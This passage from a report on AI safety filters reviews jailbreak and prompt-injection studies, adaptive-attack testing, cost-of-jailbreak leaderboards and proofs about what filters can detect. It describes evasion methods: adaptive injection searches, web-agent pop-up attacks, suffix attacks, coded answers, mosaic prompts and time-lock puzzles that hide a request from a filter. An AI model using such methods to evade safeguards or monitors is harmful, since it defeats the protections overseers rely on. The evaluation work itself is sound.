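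Commercial pressure also narrows the margin. In *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

Anthropic also tried hiding a safeguard. When Fable 5 launched, the company planned to secretly lower the quality of its answers to people who seemed to be building rival frontier models. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust the model's answers, and Understanding AI reports that Anthropic gave way within days. Its developer account, which Willison quotes, explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. This argument has some merit, because an attacker can learn from each visible block which side of the boundary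 a request fell on. But a user who gets a bad answer because a hidden safeguard misfired has no way of knowing that, so they can't complain about it.

### Is a classifier only a better blocklist?

Critics can point out that people keep getting past classifiers, much as they get past blocklists. Schneier (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks lasted only days. On this view, a classifier is in effect a longer, less exact blocklist, and attackers only need to find something its training examples didn't cover.

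However, studies of jailbreaks may make filters look less useful than they are, because many test a model without the filters it would have in a real product. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the whole pipeline in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They ran ten published attacks with 417 harmful requests and checked both the prompts and the answers with several existing filters. Nearly every attack could be detected by at least one filter.

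An automated attack called AutoDAN succeeded 98% of the time against Mistral 7B, a small open model, with no filter in place. When each of six filters was added, the share of attempts that got past undetected ranged from 0% to 57%, with an average of 22%. Another attack succeeded 99% of the time against the model alone, but five of the six filters caught every attempt. The filters were less reliable against an attack that hides the request in a programming task. OpenAI's moderation service missed 64% of those attempts and a filter called GradSafe missed them all, while three others missed none.

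"At least one filter" is a generous standard, because a company has to choose its filter before it knows which attack is coming. It could run all six, but their false positives would add up. To measure these mistakes, Xin and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. They conclude that the filters still need a better balance between catching attacks and leaving ordinary users alone. The models were mostly small and old. Researchers had designed the attacks to beat models, not filters, so the study provides little evidence about attackers who know that a filter is there.

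Tests give better evidence when the attacks differ from the training examples and the false positive rate is kept low. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the word list performed at about chance when plain synonyms replaced the listed words. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers stopped more than 95% of attempts that included unfamiliar disguises. According to Fable 5's launch announcement, a partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on single harmful requests about hacking, and the model complied with none. Classifiers clearly generalise to new wording that defeats word lists.

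Classifiers generalise less well to a new strategy. Reassembled requests and coded answers got past the 2025 design until Anthropic changed what the classifier could read. That change made a whole kind of attack harder, which adding a phrase to a blocklist can't do, but Anthropic made it only after people had found the weakness.

Announcements of new jailbreaks settle less than jailbreakers or developers suggest. Pliny the Liberator published screenshots of Fable 5 giving information on subjects including chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that these did not show a jailbreak of its core safeguards, because a real jailbreak would have to provide meaningful help. Screenshots can't show whether a technique works on other requests, or whether a weaker model would have given the same answers.

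The effort an attacker needs is more informative. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the older pair of classifiers, four jailbreaks got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work each. Only one did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. That is a lot of work for a hobbyist, but not for a government. The effort needed also depends on who is attacking. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

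## Testing a defence against attackers who adapt to it

A test result depends on who attacks and how hard they try, as well as on the defence, as the attacks on Anthropic's classifier cascade showed. Many published results come from easy tests that use old attacks without adjusting them to the defence.

### Why a low score on known attacks means little

A *static attack* is fixed in advance, without regard to the defence under test. Suppose the caterer collects 200 peanut jailbreaks from a forum, retrains her filter until it stops them all, and reports an attack success rate of 0%. The figure is accurate, but it covers only the attacks she used to build the filter. The next cook will change his prompt when it fails.

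Keeping the 200 prompts out of the training data would help, but not enough, because the company that makes the underlying model can read the same forum and may already have patched the model against them. In FAR.AI's technical report *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) adapted most of the public jailbreaks they used instead of copying them, since they expected exact copies to fail.

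*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, with no added defence. A fixed prompt injection from AgentDojo, a popular set of tests for agents, never worked, so a tester who stopped there would have concluded that the model needed no protection. When a program revised the injection after each failure, the attack succeeded in 75% of cases.

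Image recognition researchers ran into this problem earlier. They published many defences against *adversarial examples* (images altered slightly so that a program misidentifies them), and others regularly broke these defences with variants of simple attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that tests of language model defences are now worse than that field's tests were a decade ago.

### How *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 defences

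Nasr and colleagues, whose employers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 recent defences. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests. Three add protective wording to the prompt, three retrain the model on examples of attacks, four are classifiers, and two rely on a secret, such as a hidden check. The researchers tested two of the 12 against jailbreaks and the other ten against prompt injections.

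All the attackers wrote some text, saw how close it came to working and built on their best attempts. Three automated methods did this in different ways:

- *Gradient search* uses the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes of wording would make the forbidden answer more likely. The researchers consider it unreliable for language models and used it on only one defence.
- *Reinforcement learning* trains a second language model as the attacker. It makes five attempts in a session and sees the defended model's response and a score after each one. The researchers ran 32 sessions per case and adjusted the attacker to favour whatever had scored well.
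- *Evolutionary search* keeps a pool of earlier attempts. One language model rewrites some of them and another grades the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries.

More than 500 people also took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it read their text, but nobody told them which defences were running. The contest gave more points for shorter successful attacks, to encourage people to keep looking for new ideas.

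The researchers tested each defence with the attacks they thought most likely to beat it, so they did not try every method on every defence. They checked the successful attacks by hand.

### What happened to the defences

The researchers added two of the prompting defences to Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions. Fixed attacks then succeeded 1% of the time against Spotlighting, which marks off parts of the text, and 4% against Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Evolutionary search succeeded 99% of the time against both. With neither defence added, the attack success rate against Meta SecAlign was 96% in the researchers' tests, compared with 2% in its developers' tests. Attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks.

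The results for defences that a company can add to an existing model depended partly on the model:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search | Ordinary tasks Gemini completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
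| Protect AI (classifier) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

On Gemini, three of the four classifiers let through at least 90% of the adapted attacks, and PIGuard let through 71%. Many of the successful injections contained nothing obviously harmful. They presented the attacker's action as a routine step the agent had to complete before finishing the user's task. A classifier strict enough to catch such text would also block a lot of ordinary office email. PIGuard and Protect AI already cut the number of ordinary tasks Gemini completed by about half.

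The contestants, as a group, succeeded on all 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both they and the search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the contestants, because one success by anyone counted for the whole group, while the search had only one run at each combination. Only three contestants attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

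### What the results leave open

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether attackers could break these defences, not how much effort it would take, so they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. They don't consider a defence truly secure if a cluster of chips can overcome it in a day. That standard is right for a bank's encryption, but a caterer might be satisfied with a filter that makes most cooks give up after ten minutes. The study doesn't measure whether these defences would do that.

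When the search succeeded, however, the median number of queries was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. A patient person could send that many by hand, but the search also used a strong language model to write its attempts and, against classifiers, had access to their confidence scores.

The contest gives some evidence that a beaten defence can still slow attackers down. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. But on five of six models, submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it. PromptGuard probably didn't help the attackers. Contestants varied greatly in skill and effort, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

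Nasr and colleagues also left out designs in which the agent plans its actions before reading any untrusted text. An injection can't change a plan that already exists, so the attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. The researchers add that such designs suit only some tasks. Because the tests excluded these designs, the results are strong evidence against relying on prompts, training or classifiers alone, but they are not evidence against structural defences.

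### Running a sound test

If the caterer sees a new filter advertised with an attack success rate of 1%, she should first ask what the attackers in the test had to work with. Some see only the model's answers, some also see the filter's scores, and some can inspect the model's internal calculations. She also needs to know how many attempts and how much time or money they had, because a 1% success rate is much less impressive if the attackers had a single try than if they had a week.

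The test should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This rule is standard in computer security and goes back to an 1883 article on military ciphers by Auguste Kerckhoffs. The defence MELON runs the model a second time with a different instruction and checks for actions that occur in both runs. On the open model Llama 3.3, the attack search succeeded 76% of the time without information about this check and 95% of the time with it.

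The attackers then need a real chance to adjust. For *RAISED*, a defence against prompt injection, researchers tried an automated attack tool that learns from its partial successes, but it got no useful signal from the defended model. *RAISED* (2026) treats this as a failed test, not as evidence of a strong defence, and limits its claims to static attacks. The choice of attacking model matters too. In the tests for *MetaPI* (2026), a GPT model succeeded only 29% of the time as an attacker, because its safety training made it refuse to write prompt injections. A tester who used only that model would have overestimated every defence. Checking that an attack works on an undefended model catches many of these problems.

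Some of the attackers should be skilled people. A small company can't run a contest with 500 entrants, but its developers can spend a few days trying to break their own filter, and they are often well placed to find its weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues also ask researchers to release defences in a form that outsiders can easily try.

Someone has to check the successes by hand, because automated scorers make mistakes that attackers can exploit. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score but revealed nothing about the defence. FAR.AI had three automated judges score each answer, and its staff labelled 600 answers for comparison. The judges wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests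 would score only about 69%, too low for FAR.AI to call it universal. FAR.AI's counts are therefore more likely too low than too high.

Finally, the results should include false positives, measured on harmless requests that include some alarming-looking ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, give the example of asking how to make a bomb-shaped cake. They set several detectors to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, then attacked each one with full knowledge of how it worked. One detector's catch rate fell almost to zero, while their own still caught 85% of adapted jailbreaks on a small, old model. That is promising, but the researchers designed the attack on their detector themselves, and most of the 12 defences in Nasr and colleagues' study had also looked strong in their developers' tests. A 5%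 false positive rate is also about a hundred times the rate at which Anthropic's final 2026 system refused real traffic.

### Adaptive tests in 2026

Later tests of prompt injection defences have mostly found the same gap between static and adaptive attacks, although its size varies. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes an adaptive test that needs only a small number of queries to a language model. In its tests, PIGuard stopped every static attack on GPT-4o Mini but let through 28% of the adapted ones. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that let through few static attacks, including PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign, let through up to 50% of adaptive ones on a small open model. The tests for *MetaPI*, from November, found no defence that both resisted adaptive attacks and let the agent do its job well.

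The highest recent attack success rates are against web agents, which click and type on websites for a user. For *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 360 attack pages from copies of ten real sites. Each page had an ordinary-looking pop-up, such as a sign-in notice, with a button that led somewhere harmful. The button's destination didn't appear in the screenshot that many defences inspect. The attacker knew how each defence worked and could reword and restyle the pop-up for up to ten rounds, guided by the defence's responses.

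The researchers counted an attack as a full success only if the agent completed the harmful action, such as typing login details or downloading a malicious file, before the defence raised an alarm. By this measure, the attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average. The rate was almost the same for agents that see only screenshots (ten defence set-ups) as for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links (11 set-ups). Successful pages also worked on other agents without further changes, so an attacker could practise on their own agent before attacking someone else's.

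Structural defences have done better so far, and *AutoDojo* reports that some still gave protection when the attacks adapted. But *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most of the headline results for structural defences also come from static tests. Some developers have attacked their own designs, but nobody has yet independently tested the whole group against adaptive attacks, as Nasr and colleagues did with the other defences. Buyers should ask vendors of structural defences the same questions they would ask any other vendor.

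### The price of a jailbreak

If skilled attackers can eventually beat most defences, a developer also needs to know how much effort that takes. FAR.AI's leaderboard measures this effort in dollars. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 techniques, such as role-play, false claims of authority and encoded text, that an attacker can combine in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

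Testing every combination on every forbidden request would have been impractical, so the researchers worked in stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and hacking. If a combination worked on at least half of the requests in an area, they tested it on 24 new ones, and if it passed that stage, on the full set of 72. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set.

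| Model (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software and picks attacks at random, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. An expert would spend much less attacking the weaker models, since 77% of the red-teamer's attacks on Grok were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. Costs also vary by subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of getting hacking help from Grok at $24.

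FAR.AI used the same attacks to define a *Minimal Standard* for safeguards. To meet it, a model must not reliably give dangerous help in response to these techniques or easily found combinations of them. FAR.AI considers this fair because other companies already use the necessary defences and have described them publicly. A model that passes isn't necessarily secure, because the standard covers only static attacks. Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly revise an attack against a live model. They consider these methods especially effective against the best-defended models, but too expensive to run on this scale.

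### Two calculations about failed attacks

If 1,000 attacks drawn at random from a pool all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the attacks in the pool would work. This is because, if a share p would work, the chance that all 1,000 fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this limit when none succeed. Showing that the rate is below 0.03% would take 10,000 random attempts that all fail.

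That 0.3% limit still allows 300,000 working jailbreaks in a pool of 100 million combinations. It also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way from the same pool, so it doesn't cover a new technique or an attacker who chooses well. If Nasr and colleagues' fixed injection failed in all 80 of their test cases, the same method would put its success rate on GPT-5 Mini below about 4%. That could be correct for the fixed injection, but the search still succeeded 75% of the time.

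A defence that stops 99% of attempts will probably fail against someone who keeps trying for an afternoon. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 14% over 15 attempts and 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) over 100. If the service suspends an account after ten attempts, the chance per account drops to about 10%, which is one reason to combine a filter with account monitoring.

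The 63% figure can be too high or too low when attempts aren't independent. A hundred small variations on one bad idea may all fail for the same reason, while an attacker who learns from each refusal can have a better than 63% chance of succeeding.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol passed one test and failed another

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found one in every round of its testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI often needed only hours to find one, and that the jailbreaks unlocked hacking help even on long tasks where the model worked as an agent, and seemed to leave its hacking ability intact. As of late November 2026, AISI's list of posts includes no report on this work, so the account comes from OpenAI, which had little reason to exaggerate the failure of its own safeguards.

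Both results can be true because the attackers had very different advantages. FAR.AI settled on its attacks before the test, and its software sent them through the same interface that any paying customer uses. AISI's experts changed their attacks as they went. OpenAI also gave them the exact wording of its policies, the written reasoning of the model that checks for harmful content, and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. AISI could therefore see why an attempt failed, which an ordinary attacker has to guess, so "within hours" is a poor estimate of how long a criminal would need. But a criminal who found the same prompts could have used them until OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks.

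Timing may also have mattered. Before releasing the model on 9 July, OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported. FAR.AI tested the released version the following week. AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

Test results for GPT-5.5 were similarly split. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it, while AISI did, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In February 2026 AISI also announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. FAR.AI's test deliberately excluded this technique, among others.

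OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 hours of computing on AI chips. With the blocking safeguards switched off, the best jailbreak it found let the model solve 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the figure was 10.0%, and after OpenAI added further protections it fell to 0%. That 0% is a static result, measured against one known attack after it had been patched, so AISI's findings are the better guide to what a new attack could do.

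A developer can use both kinds of test. FAR.AI's is easy enough to repeat for every new model, and it exposes a weakness that an amateur could exploit. Expert testing is slower. The experts nearly always succeed eventually, so the time they need is more informative than whether they succeed. Davies reports that for some models the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months. He credits the developers' work on safeguards, because models' scores on tests of general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted jailbreaks.

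## What can and cannot be proved about a filter

A mathematical proof can cover every attack of a given kind, including those nobody has thought of, whereas even weeks of expert testing cover only the attacks that someone tried. Researchers have proved that certain filters withstand certain changes to a prompt, and that some filtering problems have no perfect solution. Both results depend on assumptions that headlines tend to omit.

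### Erasing words and checking what remains

Some automated attacks add a string of odd-looking tokens to the end of a harmful request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence against these attacks called *erase-and-check*, which is built around an ordinary filter. The procedure runs the filter on the whole prompt, then repeatedly erases one token from the end and runs the filter again, until it has erased d tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the procedure blocks the prompt.

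Suppose that d is 3, that each word is one token, and that the caterer's filter recognises "give me a peanut biscuit recipe" as forbidden. A cook discovers that the filter lets the request through if she adds "lamp quickly seven". Erase-and-check runs the filter on four texts:

1. "give me a peanut biscuit recipe lamp quickly seven"
2. "give me a peanut biscuit recipe lamp quickly"
3. "give me a peanut biscuit recipe lamp"
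4. "give me a peanut biscuit recipe"

The fourth text is the original request, so the filter flags it and the procedure blocks the prompt. The same argument works for any suffix of at most d tokens, because one of the erasures removes exactly the suffix. The filter may miss every other version, but the procedure blocks the prompt if the filter flags even one. The procedure needs at most d + 1 filter calls, one for the whole prompt and one for each erasure.

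The caterer can therefore work out a guaranteed catch rate without running any attacks. If her filter catches 92% of plain harmful requests, erase-and-check catches at least 92% of them with any suffix of up to d tokens added. Kumar and colleagues measured the 92% figure using Llama 2, an open language model, as the filter on 520 harmful requests. A much smaller classifier they trained for the job caught all 120 requests in its test set. When this classifier ran without the erasures, an automated search found suffixes of only 12 tokens that made it miss every harmful prompt.

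The guarantee comes with more false positives, because each extra check is another chance for the filter to make a mistake. If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless texts and its mistakes are independent, running it on 21 versions of each prompt (d = 20) raises the rate to about 2.1%. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, erase-and-check wrongly blocked about 3% of simple harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 2% with the small classifier. Some of these mistakes are unavoidable. A cook with an allergic customer might ask for "a biscuit recipe with peanut substitutes". Erasing the last word leaves "a biscuit recipe with peanut", so if the filter correctly flags that shorter request, erase-and-check will block the original too.

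An attacker can also put the extra tokens somewhere other than the end. The procedure then has to erase more combinations, and the number rises quickly. For a prompt of 30 tokens and d = 3:

| Where the attacker adds up to three tokens | Texts the filter has to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 4 |
| In one block, anywhere | 88 |
| Scattered anywhere | 4,526 |

With the small classifier, checking a short prompt for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds on average on a powerful chip. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered its tokens, so a developer could reasonably decide to leave out that protection. They also found that, in the simplest case, checking a random 30% of the versions caught more than 90% of attacks, but without the guarantee.

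### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* came from image recognition, where a program classifies many copies of a picture, each with random noise added, and takes a majority vote. A small change by an attacker affects too few votes to alter the result. For text, *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes a version in which each copy keeps only a random selection of the prompt's meaningful tokens. Suppose a prompt has 30 such tokens, an attacker changes two of them, and each copy keeps five. The chance that a copy contains neither changed token is (25 × 24) / (30 × 29), or 69%. If the filter would have flagged 90% of copies of the original prompt, the attacker can affect at most 31% of the votes, so the filter still flags at least 59% of copies and blocks the prompt. If each copy keeps ten tokens, only 44% of copies avoid the changed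 tokens, and the attacker could change the majority. Keeping fewer tokens strengthens the guarantee but gives the filter less text to judge.

Erase-and-check is stronger against suffixes than a majority vote because it needs only one flag. When Kumar and colleagues changed erase-and-check to use a majority vote, it could guarantee protection only against suffixes up to half as long.

A related defence, SmoothLLM, sends altered copies of the prompt to the model and combines the answers. Robey reports in his thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), that even one additional query can make a model up to 20 times more robust, with a modest drop in its ordinary performance. The guarantee in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes that an attacker's suffix almost always stops working once enough of its characters change, and that the attacker can't adjust the suffix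 in response to the altered copies. The first assumption suits brittle strings found by a computer search, but an attacker can look for a suffix that still works after those changes.

### Why these guarantees don't cover a full rewrite

Erase-and-check works because the original request is still there, word for word, once the added tokens are erased. If the cook asks instead for biscuits made with the main ingredient of satay sauce, erasing tokens will never produce the word "peanut". Smoothing also fails against this kind of rewrite, because its guarantee covers only a limited number of changed tokens and a rewrite may change all of them.

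Raising the limit would not help, because a guarantee that allowed the attacker to change all 30 tokens of a forbidden prompt would cover every 30-token prompt, and the filter would have to block the harmless ones too. A guarantee for rewrites would need an exact measure of closeness in meaning, which nobody has. The output check in the "purple" experiment could cover all prompts only because its rule defined forbidden answers exactly, by a single word.

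When a defence is advertised as guaranteed, as in the title of *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), readers should check which changes to the prompt the guarantee covers. Most jailbreaks shared online are stories and role-plays, which can change a request far more than a short suffix does.

### Judging meaning is undecidable in general

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue that no filter can reliably judge what a text means. They start with computer programs, since models often write them and a developer may want to block the harmful ones. A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that every question about what a program does is undecidable, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

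Suppose a perfect filter could determine whether any given program will print a peanut recipe. For any program X, we could write a new program that silently runs X and prints a peanut recipe if X ever finishes. The filter would block the new program exactly when X finishes, so we could use the filter to determine whether any program finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that, so the perfect filter can't exist.

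The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. They point to malware detection as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice. Undecidability rules out a filter that makes no mistakes in either direction, but a developer can still block every program the filter can't prove harmless. Such a filter would never let a harmful program through, though it would also block many useful ones.

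Their next result applies to texts of limited length. It makes three assumptions:

- The model can put its answer into any code the user describes.
- The user may know a code that the filter doesn't.
- A coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden, if the user can decode it.

For any harmless-looking answer, there is a code that turns a forbidden text into that answer. A recipe for raisin biscuits might be a peanut recipe in which "raisins" means peanuts. A filter that reads only the answer can't rule this out, so it can guarantee that no forbidden text gets through only by blocking everything.

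This proof is valid, but it assumes the filter must account for every possible code. A real attacker has to choose a code before seeing the answer, explain it to the model, and hope the model uses it accurately. A filter that reads the question and answer together may find that explanation. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't cover filters of this kind. Anthropic's exchange classifier is one such filter, and attackers found it considerably harder to beat than separate input and output filters.

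### Building a forbidden answer from permitted parts

Besides undecidability, another obstacle is that a user can sometimes get a forbidden answer without receiving any forbidden text. In what Glukhov and colleagues call a *mosaic prompt*, the user splits a forbidden whole into harmless parts, asks for each in a separate conversation, and puts them together. For example, a cook could ask for a recipe's dry ingredients in one conversation and the wet ones in another. Even a perfect judge of single conversations would allow both requests, since both are harmless. The paper's example is ransomware, which can be split this way because ordinary software also needs to encrypt files.

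The argument applies even to a filter that allows only two answers, "yes" and "no". A computer stores a text as a sequence of ones and zeros, so a user could in principle ask for each digit in a new conversation, with "yes" for one and "no" for zero, and then reconstruct the text. On this argument, an output filter is completely safe only if it allows a single answer, which would make the model useless.

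In practice, extracting a recipe of 1,800 characters, stored as eight digits each, would take 14,400 conversations, one per digit. The model would have to use exactly the same recipe every time, and the user would have to keep asking such strange questions without being stopped. An input filter or account monitoring would have thousands of chances to detect them.

Ordinary mosaics are more worrying because they need only a few requests, but the user has to know how to divide the task and reassemble the parts. Someone who could do that for a complicated weapon may already need less help than the person the filter is meant to stop. The risk is greater if the model can supply the plan, or if it controls software that combines the parts.

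### Hiding a request behind a time-lock puzzle

Glukhov and colleagues' arguments mostly concern answers. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use a tool from cryptography to prove that a fast filter can't always recognise a harmful prompt before a slower, more powerful model reads it.

A *time-lock puzzle* is a problem that is quick to set but slow to solve. It lets someone lock a message so that nobody can read it until they have done a certain amount of work. The best-known version, from 1996, uses repeated squaring. The setter multiplies two prime numbers to get n, then picks a starting number r and a number of steps t. The solver squares r, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, and repeats this with each result until they have done t steps. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help.

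With the tiny primes 7 and 11, n is 77. If r is 2 and t is 10, the solver gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The setter has a shortcut because she knows the primes. Squaring 2 ten times raises it to the power 1,024 (2¹⁰). Euler's theorem lets her replace that exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which is 4, so she only has to calculate 2⁴ = 16. In real puzzles, n has hundreds of digits and t can be in the billions. The setter still needs only a few thousand multiplications, while the solver has to do billions in a row.

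The attack on the filter has four steps:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and uses its solution as the key to encrypt a harmful request. To anyone without the solution, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random ones and zeros.
2. She hides these digits in an ordinary-looking prompt. A program that writes text makes many random choices, such as whether to write "biscuit" or "cookie". She lets the digits make the choices instead of chance.
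3. The filter reads the prompt. It can recover the digits, but it can't tell them from random ones without solving the puzzle, and it doesn't have time for that.
4. The model recovers the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

If the filter blocked this prompt, it would have to block ordinary prompts too, because it can't tell them apart. The proof assumes that repeated squaring has no shortcut for people who don't know the primes, which cryptographers have believed for decades but haven't proved. It also assumes that ordinary prompts vary enough to hide the digits, and that the filter runs much faster than the model.

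The biggest assumption is that the model looks for hidden puzzles and uses its time to solve them (step 4), which Ball and colleagues admit is contrived. They prove that for any model there is another that has this flaw and behaves almost identically on ordinary prompts, but not that any existing model has it. A company that puts an external filter on an untrusted model therefore can't rule out the flaw, but the cook can't use the theorem to get a peanut recipe from a normal chatbot.

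Ball and colleagues defend contrived examples by citing the 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which exploited a type of flaw that people had considered theoretical. Further theorems cover models that cooperate with attackers, for example by sharing a secret key. The filter then fails even if it has far more time, because finding the hidden request would take more computation than is feasible.

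### Which filters escape the time-lock result

A filter with about as much computing power as the model could solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues object that a company with such a filter might as well use it in place of the untrusted model, and would then have to ask whether the filter is safe. This objection is strong if the model is untrustworthy, but weaker if the developer trusts its model not to deliberately help attackers and worries only that users will fool it. Such a developer might well run a second large model to check suspicious requests.

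The theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's inner workings. Anthropic's probes read the numbers the model computes as it works, so the theorem doesn't cover them. By the time a model acts on a decrypted request, those numbers may well reflect what the request is about. Nobody has proved that a probe would catch such a request, but Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires more than filters outside the model.

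An output filter has a still simpler advantage because the model in the construction answers the hidden request as if the attacker had asked it openly, so a peanut recipe is readable in the output. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem against output filters, but it applies when the harm in an answer is itself too hard to detect. Their example is a complex business plan that would quietly exclude certain kinds of customer. They agree that filtering the output is straightforward if a filter can easily recognise a harmful answer.

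A filter could also avoid this limit if someone found a fast way to do the repeated squaring. A large enough quantum computer would provide one by finding the two primes that give the puzzle's setter a shortcut. Other researchers have built time-lock puzzles from Learning With Errors, a problem about lattices (grids of points in many dimensions) that may withstand quantum computers. Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof works with those puzzles. Their current main theorem doesn't depend on lattice problems, so a new way of solving them wouldn't affect it.

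### The argument from NIST

In June 2026 NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof is from *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), an article in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* by Vassilev, a senior scientist at the agency.

The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel's theorem shows that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement in mathematics, and Chaitin's version is about how far a computer can compress a text. A very short program can print the letter "a" a million times, but most long texts can't be printed by a program much shorter than the text itself.

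A checker can never prove, for any specific prompt, that no program shorter than a million bits prints it, although this is true of infinitely many prompts. If it could, we could write a program that goes through every prompt and every possible proof, stops at the first proof the checker accepts, and prints the prompt it is about. This program would contain only some fixed instructions and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write down, so it would be much shorter than a million bits. But the checker has proved that no program that short prints this prompt, which is a contradiction.

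In a preprint of December 2025, Vassilev wrongly concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The checker can't prove a statement about the length of the shortest program that prints the prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without knowing that length. Every prompt in the proof is in the set that the policy already blocks. A filter that blocks everything is a counterexample, because the theorem applies to it but no prompt gets through.

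The preprint's second theorem covers real models, which can read only a limited amount of text at once. That limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a gigantic list could in principle classify them all correctly. Vassilev makes a sounder practical point, that Earth does not have enough resources to test every prompt that fits.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses the same kind of mathematics to reach a narrower conclusion. Any verifier that never certifies a case that breaks the rules will also be unable to certify some complicated cases that follow them. For a filter that allows only what it can prove safe, this means some unavoidable false positives, not missed attacks. Hasan suggests asking for a proof with each case, which the theorem still permits.

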